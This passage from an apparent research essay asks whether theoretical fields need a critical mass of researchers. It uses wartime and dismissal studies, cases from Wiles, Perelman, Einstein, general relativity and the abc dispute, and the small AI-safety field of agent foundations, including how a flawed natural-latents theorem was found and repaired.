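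Losing a scientist who had given criticism and advice also did more harm than losing one who had supplied materials, tools or technical work. Immunology is a laboratory science, so one would expect its researchers to miss the tools most. If even they depend heavily on colleagues to discuss and criticize their ideas, that need is not peculiar to theory. It may just be easier to see in theorists because they have fewer other needs. Oettl's results also suggest that counting papers can miss the damage, which is a reason for caution about every study that relies on such a count.

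### Scientists without the foreign journals

Einstein's lighthouse keeper could work alone because books and letters would still reach him. In 1914, most stopped crossing the front lines. Iaria, Schwarz and Waldinger, in *Frontier Knowledge and Scientific Production*, studied scientists on both sides during the First World War and the boycott of German and Austrian science that followed. Scientists cited recent work from abroad less often, and the titles of the two camps' papers became less similar.

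Iaria and colleagues compared scientists who had relied on leading research from abroad before the First World War with those who had relied on leading research from home. Both groups lived through the war, but only the first lost its main sources, so the comparison helps separate that loss from the war's other disruptions. The first group went on to publish fewer papers in top journals, produce less work that earned a Nobel nomination, and introduce fewer new scientific words, a rough measure of new concepts.

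The quality of the missing work mattered a great deal. Iaria and colleagues report that scientists who had depended on the most cited 1 per cent of research lost twice as much productivity as those who had depended on the top 3 per cent. The most prolific scientists' productivity fell most in absolute terms, though they also had the most to lose. A few excellent papers from elsewhere thus appear to help a researcher more than many good ones.

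This is the strongest evidence that an isolated researcher still depends on a field, but it comes from scientists in general and does not show whether theorists lost more than experimenters. An experimenter cut off from foreign journals can go on measuring, while a theorist may spend years proving what someone abroad has already proved. But an experimenter may miss a new technique that cannot be worked out at a desk. The war and the boycott also interrupted visits and correspondence, so part of the damage may come from the loss of discussion and criticism rather than the loss of journals.

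### Losing one colleague and losing a field

The best-supported finding for theorists is that losing a good co-author reduced their output. The evidence comes directly from Soviet mathematicians and less directly from German physicists, who included experimentalists as well as theorists. Mathematics students lost a great deal when their teachers left. Established mathematicians may have lost little or nothing when a colleague in their department was dismissed, though the estimates are too imprecise to exclude a moderate effect. Being cut off from the best foreign work harmed scientists generally, and there is no obvious reason why theorists would be an exception.

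None of these findings establishes a minimum size for a field. After the dismissals, Germany still had 183 university mathematicians, who could read the work of hundreds more abroad and write to them. The Soviet Union kept about nine tenths of its mathematicians. An American biologist who loses a co-author still belongs to a field of thousands. If a theoretical field needs at least ten people, all of these researchers worked in fields far above that minimum.

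Averaging the effects of losing a single colleague can also miss a nearby threshold. If economists studied a hundred ten-person seminars whose members each come only if at least five others do, they would find that losing one member had no effect on the other nine. They might conclude that attendance does not depend on colleagues, but every seminar would collapse if it lost four more members.

Waldinger's method also could not detect harm that fell equally on all departments, because he compared departments with one another and removed any change common to the whole country. Suppose that the destruction of Göttingen's mathematics department made every mathematician in Germany 10 per cent less productive, because all of them had relied on its lectures and criticism. Productivity would fall as much at Münster, which had dismissed nobody in mathematics, as at Breslau, and the estimated effect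 would be zero. If he is right that German scientists talked mainly across universities, harm of this kind is quite likely, and the field could have been seriously damaged even though he found no local effect.

Large fields can also replace lost researchers, which small fields may be unable to do. Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin later examined whole subfields after the unexpected deaths of 452 eminent life scientists. Papers by the dead scientists' former co-authors fell by 20.7 per cent, while papers by newcomers rose by 8.6 per cent, according to Lab Manager's *New Science Blooms after Star Researchers Die, Study Finds*. The newcomers mostly came from neighbouring areas of biology, which had plenty of trained people who could see an opportunity. In a theoretical field of five people, nearly everyone may be a former co-author of the person who died, and there may be no outsiders who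 know the formalism well enough to take over.

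## Historical cases of lone theorists and theoretical communities

Economists need hundreds of researchers for a natural experiment, so the evidence on how one or two theorists fare alone has to come from history. Historical cases are a badly biased sample, because lone theorists who succeed become famous and those who fail usually leave little for a historian to find. In 1908, the academy of sciences in Göttingen announced a prize for a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, and 621 proofs arrived in the first year, all of them wrong. Most came from amateurs whose names hardly anyone remembers. Andrew Wiles, who also worked mostly alone, collected the prize in 1997 and became the subject of books and a film.

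Suppose 1,000 theorists work alone on hard problems and 20 succeed, while 100 work with close colleagues and 10 succeed. A history of great discoveries would then include twice as many lone theorists, even though those with colleagues succeeded five times as often. Accounts of individual careers also favor successes. In 1984, Louis de Branges of Purdue University proved the Bieberbach conjecture, a famous problem about functions of complex numbers. Many experts doubted the proof until participants in a Leningrad seminar checked it. De Branges later announced proofs of the Riemann hypothesis, which other mathematicians did not accept. Accounts of what one determined person can do usually mention only his proof of the Bieberbach conjecture.

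Historians also remember names better than conversations, so even successful theorists may look more solitary than they were. Historical cases can therefore show what is possible and at what stage other people became involved, but not how often lone theorists succeed.

### Proofs worked out alone

Fermat's Last Theorem is the claim that no positive whole numbers satisfy *a*ⁿ + *b*ⁿ = *c*ⁿ when *n* is greater than 2. In 1986, Ken Ribet proved that the theorem would follow from part of a conjecture linking two kinds of mathematical object, elliptic curves and modular forms. Andrew Wiles, a professor at Princeton, spent the next seven years on that conjecture and told almost nobody, because he thought spectators would ruin his concentration. He worked without a group but still relied on others in his field. He chose the problem because of Ribet's result, and at a conference in 1991 his former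 supervisor, John Coates, told him about a student, Matthias Flach, whose new method became central to the proof.

In January 1993, Wiles confided in a colleague, Nicholas Katz. Wiles lectured on the riskiest part of the proof in a graduate course so that Katz could examine it. The students, who did not know what the calculations were for, soon stopped coming. Katz thought the method worked. Wiles announced the proof in Cambridge that June, and six referees, including Katz, divided the 200-page manuscript among them. While reading line by line and e-mailing Wiles questions, Katz found a step that Wiles could not justify. He had missed this gap when he examined the same part of the argument during the course.

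Wiles spent months trying to close the gap alone, then asked a former student, Richard Taylor, to join him. In September 1994, he realised that an approach he had abandoned three years earlier could replace the broken step. The proof appeared in 1995, together with a joint paper by Taylor and Wiles on the repair. It is hard to say how much Taylor's presence mattered, since the decisive idea came to Wiles. The critic's role is much clearer, because Wiles, a leading number theorist, had worked alone for seven years and did not know that his proof was incomplete.

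Grigori Perelman worked alone for about as long. The Poincaré conjecture is, roughly, the claim that a finite three-dimensional space without edges must be a three-dimensional sphere if every loop in it can shrink to a point. Richard Hamilton had proposed to prove it with Ricci flow, a process that smooths out a curved space much as heat spreads through metal, but the flow could break down in ways he could not control. Perelman learned about this work in the United States in the early 1990s and returned to St Petersburg in 1995. He told *The New Yorker* in 2006 that he had written to Hamilton hoping to collaborate, and had decided to work alone after receiving no answer.

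Perelman posted three papers online in 2002 and 2003. They came to about 70 pages and proved both the Poincaré conjecture and Thurston's much more general conjecture about all three-dimensional spaces. Three pairs of mathematicians then spent about three years writing out the details, and one of their accounts filled a book of some 500 pages. Bruce Kleiner and John Lott found gaps and some incorrect statements in the papers, but Perelman's methods were enough to repair them all.

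Perelman alone had the idea and got it essentially right, and six people took several years to check it. They could do it because they already knew the subject. John Morgan, a co-author of the long book, had published an account of an earlier theorem of Thurston's in 1984, and the audience Thurston had spent years teaching was ready for a proof of his conjecture. Perelman also lectured and answered questions at several American universities in 2003.

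Yitang Zhang's proof needed much less effort from its critics. The twin prime conjecture is the claim that infinitely many pairs of primes differ by 2. Before 2013, nobody had proved that infinitely many pairs differ by less than some fixed number, however large. Zhang, a lecturer at the University of New Hampshire who had published very little, proved it for 70 million. He worked alone, starting from a method that Daniel Goldston, János Pintz and Cem Yıldırım had introduced in 2005. The *Annals of Mathematics* accepted the paper in about a month, since specialists already knew nearly all the techniques.

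Other mathematicians immediately began to lower the bound. Terence Tao proposed Polymath8, an open project to which anyone could contribute through blogs and a shared wiki.

| Date | Proved by | Bound on the gap |
|---|---|---|
| May 2013 | Zhang | 70,000,000 |
| July 2013 | Polymath8 | 4,680 |
| November 2013 | James Maynard | 600 |
| April 2014 | Polymath8, using Maynard's method | 246 |

Polymath8 reduced the bound the most, by a factor of about 15,000 in two months. But Zhang had already shown that a finite bound exists, which was the harder conceptual step. Maynard, a postdoctoral researcher, then found a simpler method that also gives bounds for groups of three or more primes, which Zhang's did not. Tao found much the same idea independently at about the same time, so perhaps the field was ready for it. The sequence fits the view that individuals open up a subject and larger groups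 develop it. But it is a single example, and a problem with a number to improve is unusually easy to divide among volunteers.

Zhang's career also illustrates the selection problem. In 2007, he posted a proof on a different question about primes, which was not accepted. If he had died in 2012, nobody would cite him as evidence about solitary work.

### Einstein's interlocutors

Einstein recommended the solitude of lighthouses to young theorists, but he did not do his own best work in isolation. At the patent office in Bern, he discussed physics with a colleague, Michele Besso, the only person he thanked in the 1905 paper on special relativity. He also met regularly with two friends, Conrad Habicht and Maurice Solovine, to read philosophy and physics. None of the three was a leading physicist, so a theorist can have good discussions without other leading researchers.

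General relativity, Einstein's theory of gravity, took him eight years and more help. *The Reinvention of General Relativity* (Blum, Lalli and Renn, 2015) traces the theory to a conflict between Newton's theory of gravity and special relativity. In 1907, Einstein began to treat gravity and acceleration as closely connected, starting from Galileo's principle that all bodies fall alike. By 1912, he saw that the theory would have to use the metric tensor, a mathematical object that gives the distance between neighbouring points in space and time, but he did not know the mathematics for working with it.

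Marcel Grossmann, a friend from Einstein's student days who had become a professor of geometry in Zurich, introduced him to the methods that Gregorio Ricci and Tullio Levi-Civita had developed for curved spaces. The two published a theory in 1913, with Einstein signing the part on physics and Grossmann the part on mathematics. According to Sauer (2013), *Marcel Grossmann and his contribution to the general theory of relativity*, it had every ingredient of the final theory except the correct equations for the gravitational field.

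Einstein and Grossmann had considered equations very close to the correct ones and rejected them for reasons that later proved mistaken. Working with Grossmann gave Einstein the tools but did not protect him from the error, which Grossmann shared. Besso helped him calculate the orbit of Mercury from the 1913 theory, and the result disagreed with observation. In the spring of 1915, Levi-Civita, who had no part in the collaboration, found a flaw in one of Einstein's proofs. That November, Einstein returned to the approach he had abandoned and found the right equations. He was also exchanging letters with the mathematician David Hilbert, who was working on the same problem.

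Some historians give individuals much less credit than this. According to *Einstein, Evolution of Knowledge, and the Anthropocene* (2025), Jürgen Renn presents relativity as the outcome of long-term systems of knowledge more than of personal insight. This helps explain why the problem arose when it did. But Einstein's contemporaries inherited the same physics, and Blum and colleagues themselves note that some of these physicists responded to the conflict differently. Even when a field supplies the problem and the mathematics, the pursuit of an unpopular approach can still depend on one person.

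Einstein needed critics later too. In 1936, he and Nathan Rosen submitted a paper to the *Physical Review* arguing that gravitational waves do not exist. The referee, Howard Robertson, found a mistake. When the journal sent Einstein the report, he objected to the journal showing the paper to a referee and withdrew it. Robertson then explained the mistake to Einstein's assistant, and the paper Einstein published the next year had a different conclusion. Physicists continued to dispute for another two decades whether gravitational waves carry energy.

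### General relativity from 1925 to 1970

General relativity had a brilliant founder, early confirmation and worldwide fame, yet it made little progress for a generation after the mid-1920s. Most physicists treated it as a source of small corrections to Newton's theory of gravity. Blum and colleagues add that those who worked on it often saw it as a step towards a larger theory, and pursued different candidates for that theory. General relativity returned to the mainstream from the mid-1950s onwards. Physicists came to understand gravitational waves, black holes and singularities, all of which follow from equations published in 1915.

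General relativity is the best historical case for a threshold in a theoretical field, because the theory stayed the same while the community changed. But the threshold does not appear to depend on the number of researchers. Blum, Lalli and Renn (2016), in *The renaissance of General Relativity*, refer to "only a few specialists" during the stagnation, whereas *Einsteinian ebbs and flows*, a Physics Today review of a later book on the subject, reports that plenty of people worked on the theory, generally independently and on questions far from the centre of physics. The two descriptions are compatible if many people published on relativity but few made it their main subject. Either way, there were enough of them to discuss the theory with one another, had they been in contact.

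*The dynamics of collaboration networks and the history of general relativity, 1925–1970* (Lalli, Howey and Wintergrün, 2020) measures that contact among 971 people who worked on the theory in those years. Of these, 770 came from a publication database, and the other 201, whom the database had missed, came mostly from conference proceedings, reviews and lists of dissertations. Relativists rarely wrote papers together, so co-authorship alone would have missed most of their contacts. Lalli and colleagues therefore also recorded long collaborations that produced no joint paper, links between supervisors and students, and early influences that a scientist acknowledged in print. They also linked people who had been at the same institution at the same time.

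They then examined the network year by year and found that a giant component, a single connected cluster containing a large share of the network, began to form in the late 1950s and early 1960s. Before that, relativists had worked in scattered clusters or alone.

A simple model explains why such a cluster can appear quite suddenly. If links fall between people at random and each person has *k* links on average, the share *S* of a large network that belongs to the giant component satisfies

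*S* = 1 − *e*^(−*kS*).

With an average of 0.8 links per person, the only solution is zero, and the network consists of small fragments. The giant component contains 31 per cent of people at 1.2 links and 80 per cent at 2 links. The threshold is an average of one link per person, just as it is one successor per person in the branching model. It is the same for a field of 200 as for one of 2,000, so recruiting people who talk to nobody would never bring a field above it. Real scientists do not choose contacts at random, and the model does not show that research improves once the giant component forms.

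Some of the growing connection could come from how the network was built, since a network that keeps old links tends to become more connected over time. Lalli and colleagues guarded against this by also drawing the network from only the most recent eight years. A harder problem is that two relativists in the same department may never have spoken to each other. Such shared affiliations are common in the data, which contain 2,257 ties between people and institutions, compared with 1,219 relations between individuals that the three found by hand.

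New astronomy only partly explains the revival. In 1963, astronomers recognised quasars, objects so bright and so distant that ordinary physics could hardly explain them, and that December physicists and astronomers met in Texas to discuss whether gravitational collapse could. The discovery can explain why the field boomed in the 1960s, but not why it was already prepared to study quasars. The giant component had begun to form before 1963, and Blum and colleagues point out that theorists developed the tools for interpreting quasars, including Roy Kerr's description of a rotating black hole, independently of their discovery.

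Funding is harder to rule out as an explanation for the revival of relativity. After the Second World War, physics received far more money, much of it from the military, and the United States Air Force supported relativity from 1956 to 1972. Some sponsors hoped for anti-gravity devices. Blum and colleagues argue that money alone does not create good physics, and that there was no obvious reason to spend it on relativity. Lalli and colleagues likewise conclude that the revival was not a simple by-product of postwar changes. But the Air Force began its support just when relativists were starting to connect with one another, and grants paid for the conferences and postdoctoral posts that brought them together. Funding may well have contributed to the revival by creating the community, in which case the two explanations are compatible.

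Blum and colleagues think the revival happened mainly because physicists recognised how much of the theory remained unexplored and some of them deliberately built a community. Conferences in Bern in 1955 and in Chapel Hill, North Carolina, in 1957 gathered people who had known one another mainly through print, if at all. At Chapel Hill, Felix Pirani and Richard Feynman presented arguments that did much to persuade relativists that gravitational waves carry energy. This question had troubled Einstein and his successors. The necessary mathematics was decades old, but progress came once the right people discussed the question in one place.

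Connection may still have followed progress. *Visual Conceptualizations and Models of Science* (2009) summarises research by Bettencourt, Kaiser and Jasleen Kaur in which networks became denser after a period of discovery. If physicists first noticed the theory's potential and then sought one another out, the giant component would be a result of the revival. The Chapel Hill discussion suggests that contact also produced progress, and each probably encouraged the other. The size of contact's effect is unknown because there is no comparison case in which physicists held a conference every two years in the 1930s.

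### How one theorist emptied a field

The study of foliations, which mathematicians left after Thurston's early successes, declined for nearly the opposite reason to relativity. A foliation divides a space into layers, roughly like the pages of a book, although the layers may curve and wind in complicated ways. The field had attracted geometric topologists, differential geometers and specialists in dynamical systems, whereas relativity had lacked a connected community.

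Thurston recalls thinking at the time that people wanted to know the answers. Readers could see that the theorems were true without learning how to prove the next one. In terms of the branching model, an exceptionally productive theorist had lowered the number of successors per person. By 1994, Thurston believed that few mathematicians understood the subject as it had been in the 1970s, although parts of it were thriving.

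*W. P. Thurston and French mathematics* (2019) adds evidence that the subject was far from finished. In the introduction to the 1976 paper that supposedly ended it, Thurston called for more work, especially with the geometrical methods of earlier researchers, because his own method produced foliations that were hard to picture. Decades later, Gaël Meigniez returned to Thurston's ideas and obtained unexpected results. He showed that a very broad class of spaces with four or more dimensions have foliations in which every layer comes arbitrarily close to every point. This cannot happen on, for example, the three-dimensional sphere, so a famous theorem about three dimensions does not extend to higher ones. Anyone could have worked on such questions in the meantime, and the published papers preserved enough of the theory for someone to resume it.

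When Thurston turned to three-dimensional spaces, he put far more effort into checking his main proof and into teaching. Differences in talent don't affect the comparison with foliations, because Thurston worked on both. But the subjects differ, and three-dimensional spaces may have offered newcomers more good problems.

### The Italian school of algebraic geometry

From about 1885 to 1935, a few dozen mathematicians, many of them Italian, transformed the study of shapes defined by polynomial equations. Guido Castelnuovo, Federigo Enriques and Francesco Severi were the leading figures. They had many colleagues to talk to and a shared intuition for how surfaces behave, and by 1914 Castelnuovo and Enriques had classified surfaces into a small number of types. The group was several times larger than any critical mass that Kenna and Berche propose for mathematics.

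The Italian school of algebraic geometry lacked a reliable way to tell a convincing argument from a correct one. In 1904, Enriques published a proof of a central result in the theory of surfaces. The school had relied on the proof for years when Severi pointed out a serious flaw in 1921, and the repairs that he and Enriques proposed also had gaps. Henri Poincaré had proved the theorem in 1910 by methods from outside the school, but mathematicians found a satisfactory algebraic proof only in the 1960s. Severi also claimed in 1934 that certain collections of points on a surface always form a finite-dimensional space. David Mumford showed in 1968 that this is false for many surfaces.

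A theoretical community can miss errors that come from assumptions all its members share. Members of the Italian school of algebraic geometry criticised one another, as Severi's attack on Enriques shows, but they all relied on the same geometrical intuition about what happens in typical cases. Severi's influence over Italian mathematics under the Fascist government is also unlikely to have encouraged younger critics.

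Oscar Zariski, who had trained in Rome before moving to the United States, set out to write a book on the Italian theory of surfaces. By the time it appeared in 1935, he had lost confidence in many of the proofs. He then learned the new abstract algebra that Emmy Noether and others had developed, and began using it to rebuild the subject. André Weil and Bartel van der Waerden also worked on new foundations. Zariski was one of the few outsiders who could understand what the Italians meant, and he had acquired standards of proof that they did not share.

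Most of the Italian school's main results survived, including the classification of surfaces. The Italians' intuition was evidently very good, and insisting on modern rigour in 1900 might have prevented many of their discoveries. Their case shows that a community can be large and friendly enough to generate ideas for fifty years yet unable to tell which of its theorems are true.

### Mochizuki and the abc conjecture

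In August 2012, Shinichi Mochizuki of Kyoto University posted four papers, totaling more than 500 pages, that claimed to prove the abc conjecture. The conjecture concerns whole numbers *a*, *b* and *c* that have no common factor and satisfy *a* + *b* = *c*. Let *d* be the product of the different primes that divide *a*, *b* or *c*. For 1 + 8 = 9, the primes are 2 and 3, so *d* is 6, which is smaller than *c*. The conjecture is that *c* is seldom much larger than *d*. More precisely, for every positive number *ε*, only finitely many triples have *c* greater than *d*^(1+*ε*).

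Like Perelman, Mochizuki had worked alone for years and posted his result online. Perelman's readers already knew Ricci flow, but Mochizuki's had to learn a new theory, inter-universal Teichmüller theory (IUT), and hundreds of pages of his earlier work. Within months, O'Neil (2012) argued in *The ABC Conjecture has not been proved* that a proof must convince other mathematicians, and that convincing them is its author's responsibility. By that standard, a correct argument that only its author understands is not yet a proof.

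In March 2018, Peter Scholze and Jakob Stix spent a week discussing the papers with Mochizuki in Kyoto. They concluded that the proof breaks down at Corollary 3.12 of the third paper, an inequality from which the abc conjecture is supposed to follow. Mochizuki replied that they had misunderstood the theory. A journal of Mochizuki's own institute published the papers in March 2021. In *About the Study of IUT and New IUT Prizes*, Fesenko defends this choice by arguing that specially appointed editors made the decision and that 90 per cent of the world's experts in anabelian geometry, the area IUT depends on, work in Japan. If that figure is right, critics who were both competent and independent were hard to find.

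Most other mathematicians stopped paying attention. The blog post *ABC is Still a Conjecture* describes the remaining believers as a small circle in Kyoto and Nottingham. In *Final Report on the Mochizuki-Scholze-Stix Controversy*, Joshi (2025) argues that Scholze and Stix are mistaken, but that Mochizuki's proof is still incomplete and Joshi's own papers supply a sound version of the theory.

The most systematic attempt to settle the question is Project LANA, an international group based at ZEN University in Japan. It began preparatory work in 2023 and aims to write the theory in Lean, a proof assistant that checks every step of a formally written proof. In July 2026, the group published an interim report, summarised in ZEN University's *"Project LANA" Aiming for Computer Verification of IUT Theory* (2026). Many members still could not see how Corollary 3.12 follows from Theorem 3.11, the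 result just before it. The papers do not clearly explain, for instance, why two calculations of the same quantity must agree. The group suspended judgment on the proof because it could not tell whether it had found a real gap or had not understood the theory well enough.

Readers disagree about what the report implies. Woit (2026), in *Various and Sundry*, reads it as confirming a gap exactly where Scholze and Stix had located one, and concludes that the journal's refereeing failed. A commenter on the post quotes passages that complicate this reading. Scholze and Stix had argued that certain identifications are inconsistent and that correcting them would make the final inequality too weak to be useful. The LANA group agrees about the inconsistency but does not think that Mochizuki's strategy depends on those identifications. It locates the problem in much the same place but thinks the proof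 depends on a different condition, which it calls "not manifestly false" but cannot prove.

A missing argument after 14 years is a serious mark against a claimed proof, since the claimant normally has to supply it. In *On the Formalization of IUT*, Mochizuki (2026) maintains that the logic is simple and the real obstacle is social. He argues that mathematicians will not study thousands of pages unless they are already confident the theory is right, and they cannot gain that confidence without studying it. He hopes Lean code will break this circle, but in April 2026 the code was still a skeleton for part of the first of five planned stages.

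The circle Mochizuki describes would be a real threshold for a new formalism, whether the theory is right or wrong. If the theory is wrong, the circle would keep most of the people who could find the error from finding it. A proof assistant can remove doubts about an argument's logic only after someone has understood the argument well enough to write it out in full. The LANA group has so far been unable to do this for the disputed step, even with Mochizuki available to answer questions.

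The dispute has also affected researchers who took no part in it. Spektrum's *Eine neue Geometrie* describes how mathematicians are trying to free anabelian geometry, a small field with established results of its own, from its association with the conflict.

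## Agent foundations: how a very small theoretical field works

Researchers in agent foundations disagree about whether the field's small size matters. By most counts, it has fewer full-time researchers than a mid-sized physics department. It has no laboratories to pay for, and if theory needs only a good mind and time, its size should hardly matter.

### How many people work in each field

*AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (McAleese, 2025) lists organisations that work on technical AI safety and estimates the staff of each in full-time equivalents (FTE). It lists three active organisations under agent foundations: Dovetail Research with 5 FTE, CORAL with 2 and Orthogonal with 1. The ten under interpretability have a total of 122 FTE.

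The website Shallow Review sorts researchers by agenda instead of employer. It estimates that most theoretical agendas have between 1 and 10 full-time equivalents, and that the learning-theoretic agenda, which aims at a mathematical theory of intelligent agents, has 3. Its estimates are 100 to 200 for reverse engineering neural networks and 50 to 100 for sparse coding, which breaks a network's activity down into simpler features. It gives no estimate for the agenda named "Agent foundations".

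| Measure | Theory | Interpretability |
|---|---|---|
| FTE at active organisations, September 2025 | 8 | 122 |
| FTE by agenda, 2025, all estimates added up | 14 to 73 | 384 to 934 |
| Papers at three machine learning conferences, 2019 to mid-2026 | 27 | 657 |

The first and last rows count agent foundations alone. The middle row covers all theoretical agendas with an estimate, including some work on neural networks, and anyone who works on several agendas is counted more than once in its totals. The paper counts come from a language model that read the titles and abstracts of everything the conferences had accepted and sorted the safety research by subject. Agent foundations researchers often publish preprints or post on LessWrong, a discussion forum, so these counts miss much of their work.

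McAleese found organisations through Google searches and an AI research tool, then estimated their staff from their websites. He listed the Center for Human-Compatible AI at 10 FTE, but a commenter from the center said the true figure was about 18. The same commenter objected that many people work on AI safety without belonging to an AI safety organisation, and McAleese agreed. The totals also differ, with 629 FTE in the text and 645 in the table.

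These faults affect the two fields differently. All 40 FTE at the AI company Anthropic count as interpretability, while all 30 at Google DeepMind count as miscellaneous, though it also has interpretability researchers. The count misses people in agent foundations because so many of them work independently. Five people discussed below, John Wentworth, David Lorell, Abram Demski, Scott Garrabrant and Sam Eisenstat, belong to none of the three listed organisations. If all five work full time, adding them raises the count from 8 to 13. Even if agent foundations had three times as many people and interpretability had none from Anthropic, interpretability would still be more than three times as large.

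### What one to six authors have produced

The field's best-known works have few authors.

| Work | Year | Authors | Question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logical induction | 2016 | 5 | How should one assign probabilities to mathematical claims before anyone has proved or refuted them? |
| Embedded agency | 2018 | 2 | What goes wrong in theories of rational choice when the agent is part of the world it reasons about? |
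| Infra-Bayesianism | 2020 | 2 | How should an agent learn and act when none of its hypotheses describes the world exactly? |
| Finite factored sets | 2021 | 1 | How can one infer what comes before what from probabilities alone? |
| Factored space models | 2024 | 6 | How do causes at one level of description relate to causes at another? |
| Natural latents | 2025 | 2 | When can two minds translate their concepts into each other's? |
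| Condensation | 2025 | 1 | Which ways of organising a model of the world will different minds share? |

"Embedded Agency" describes open problems, while "Logical Induction" defines a precise standard for assigning probabilities to mathematical claims and proves a theorem about it. The paper treats probabilities as prices in a market where traders bet on the claims. The prices meet the standard if no trader with an efficiently computable strategy can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited amount. The five authors proved that a computer program can meet this standard, though theirs is far too slow to use.

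The typical work in the table has two authors, so researchers in this field do not seem to need large teams to have ideas. But the authors had colleagues. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit in Berkeley, California, employed or funded the people who wrote the first four works. In the decade before 2021, MIRI averaged about four publicly active researchers on agent foundations. This is above the critical mass that Kenna and Berche suggest for pure mathematics (at most two) and below the one they suggest for philosophy and theology (9.5), although neither figure is a reliable threshold.

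The table also shows how much the field depends on individuals. Garrabrant wrote or co-wrote four of the seven works. In a field this small, one person's departure could halve the number of major results. An average over hundreds of German physicists or Soviet mathematicians would not reveal this dependence.

### A wrong theorem and its repair

The theory of natural latents has an unusually complete public record of what other people add to a theorist's work. A latent variable is a quantity, such as the bias of a coin, that a model uses to explain observations but that is not itself directly observed. In *Natural Latents*, Wentworth and Lorell (2025) consider two agents who make the same predictions about what they will observe but may use different latent variables to explain their observations. They ask when one agent's latents are guaranteed to be a function of the other's, so that translation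 is possible.

Suppose the agents see two batches of 1,000 flips of the same biased coin. Someone who already knows the bias learns nothing more about the second batch from seeing the first, which is the mediation condition. Either batch alone is enough to estimate the bias fairly closely, which is the redundancy condition. A latent that meets both conditions is called natural.

The central argument is short when the conditions hold exactly. Suppose one agent's latent Λ satisfies mediation, so that the two batches are independent given Λ, and the other agent's latent Λ′ satisfies redundancy, so that either batch is enough to calculate Λ′. For any fixed value of Λ, the values of Λ′ calculated from the two batches are independent but always equal, which is possible only if neither varies. Λ therefore determines Λ′, and the first agent can translate the second agent's concept.

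Real concepts meet the conditions only approximately. For example, a batch of 1,000 coin flips typically gives the coin's bias to within one or two percentage points. The theory therefore needs proofs that small errors in the conditions lead to only small errors in the conclusions.

In August 2025, Wentworth and Lorell offered such a proof in *Resampling Conserves Redundancy (Approximately)*. They started with a latent variable about which either of two observations gives nearly all the information that the two give together. They replaced it with a new variable, sampled from the original's distribution given only the second observation. By construction, the first observation adds nothing to what the second reveals about the new variable. The theorem was that the second also adds almost nothing to what the first reveals, with an error at most nine times the original error. A larger part of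 their theory depended on this result.

Less than two months later, Jeremy Gillen and Alfred Harwood worked through the proof in a project at Dovetail. They checked each step, found it convincing, and wanted to tighten the bound. They first looked for numerical evidence that a tighter bound was possible, and found a case where the error was more than ten times the original. One of them spent a full day looking for a bug in the code. Wentworth and Lorell had seen similar violations in their own calculations and had also attributed them to numerical error. Gillen and Harwood then used software that does exact algebra, and the violation remained.

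The mistake came from combining two steps that each look harmless. The proof first shrank all the errors by making the latent informative only on rare occasions. It then used an approximation that works when two probability distributions are nearly the same. But the approximation requires the ratio of the two probabilities of each outcome to be close to 1, and shrinking both probabilities by the same factor does not change their ratio. If an outcome has probabilities of 0.2 and 0.1, shrinking them a hundredfold gives 0.002 and 0.001, which are much closer together but still differ by a factor of two.

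Wentworth and Lorell began checking the counterexample and posting updates. By the third update, they thought it more than 80 per cent likely that the flaw was fatal to "a pretty big chunk of our theory". Further work showed that the error could be any number of times larger than the original error, so replacing nine with a bigger number would not save the theorem.

The repair took about two weeks. Lorell (2025), in *Resampling Conserves Redundancy & Mediation (Approximately) Under the Jensen-Shannon Divergence*, credited Gillen and Harwood with finding the mistake and proved a similar theorem with a different measure of error. The old measure, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, weights each outcome by its probability under only one of the two distributions it compares. Suppose there are two possible outcomes, and one of them has a probability of one in a million under the first distribution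 and one in a hundred under the second. The divergence is about 0.01 when weighted by the first distribution and 0.08 when weighted by the second. As the smaller probability falls towards zero, the first figure hardly changes but the second grows without limit.

The new measure, the Jensen–Shannon divergence, compares both distributions with their average, so a large discrepancy counts no matter which distribution makes the outcome rare. With it, the new variable's errors are at most five times the sum of the three original errors, and the result covers mediation as well as redundancy. Lorell was not sure it was the right measure for the rest of the theory.

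Gillen and Harwood began as critics, but within days they were discussing the problem with Wentworth and Lorell. They reported that they had looked for counterexamples to the larger theorem and found none, which suggested that it could be rescued. When Wentworth and Lorell considered another measure of error, a reader pointed out that it might hide exactly the failures an agent would care about. Somebody had found the flaw by reading the proof closely, but the search for a replacement involved discussing several half-formed ideas, most of which failed.

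The flaw lasted less than two months, and four people did most of the work of finding and repairing it. By comparison, the Italian geometers took 17 years to notice the flaw in Enriques's proof. This is good evidence that a handful of people can check a theorem well, but it is only one case, and one in which the error was caught. If nobody at Dovetail had wanted to use the result, the false theorem might still be accepted, and nobody knows how many other false theorems remain undetected.

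The episode also shows why the number of readers matters less than what they want from a proof. Two pairs of people had seen the same warning in their calculations, and both dismissed it at first. Gillen and Harwood persisted because they couldn't improve the bound without knowing how large the error could be.

### Where theorists find interlocutors

Some people in the field have worked mostly alone. In *My research agenda in agent foundations*, Alex Altair, who later started Dovetail's research programme, describes working independently since 2022 with "no advisors or teammates". Altair compares this stage to the start of a doctorate and expects even incremental results to take years. One of Altair's main methods is explaining ideas to other people, because this exposes gaps. Altair treats a failure to convince anyone as a sign that an idea may be wrong, even if its author no longer feels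 confused.

A listener therefore helps a theorist even without supplying an idea. But the listener must know the subject well enough to notice a gap, and few people do. A mathematician stuck on a standard problem can turn to hundreds of textbooks and thousands of colleagues. Altair's problems include what it means for a system to be an agent at all, which no textbook covers.

Meetings bring some of the potential listeners together. *Announcing* (Udell, Gietelink Oldenziel and colleagues, 2025) invited applications for a five-day conference on agent foundations at Carnegie Mellon University in March 2026, the third in a series. The conference had about 35 places and six listed topics, including decision theory, causality and logical induction. Its size suggests that more people are interested in the field than the FTE counts imply, since students and academics can attend without working on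 agent foundations full time. But if 35 people were spread evenly, there would be only about six per topic, and a theorist may find just one or two who know the relevant definitions.

Close discussion can continue between such meetings. Sam Eisenstat's theory of condensation concerns how to sort the information in a model into pieces so that a typical question requires only a few of them. Demski (2025) reviewed the theory in *Condensation* to bring it to more readers. Demski's second article on it, *Condensation and relevance*, came out of conversations with Eisenstat and develops the idea that a good representation lets one answer ordinary questions at a glance. The two had been colleagues at MIRI, and their exchange continued after their group there ended, which fits the evidence that a theorist's useful colleagues need not be in the same department.

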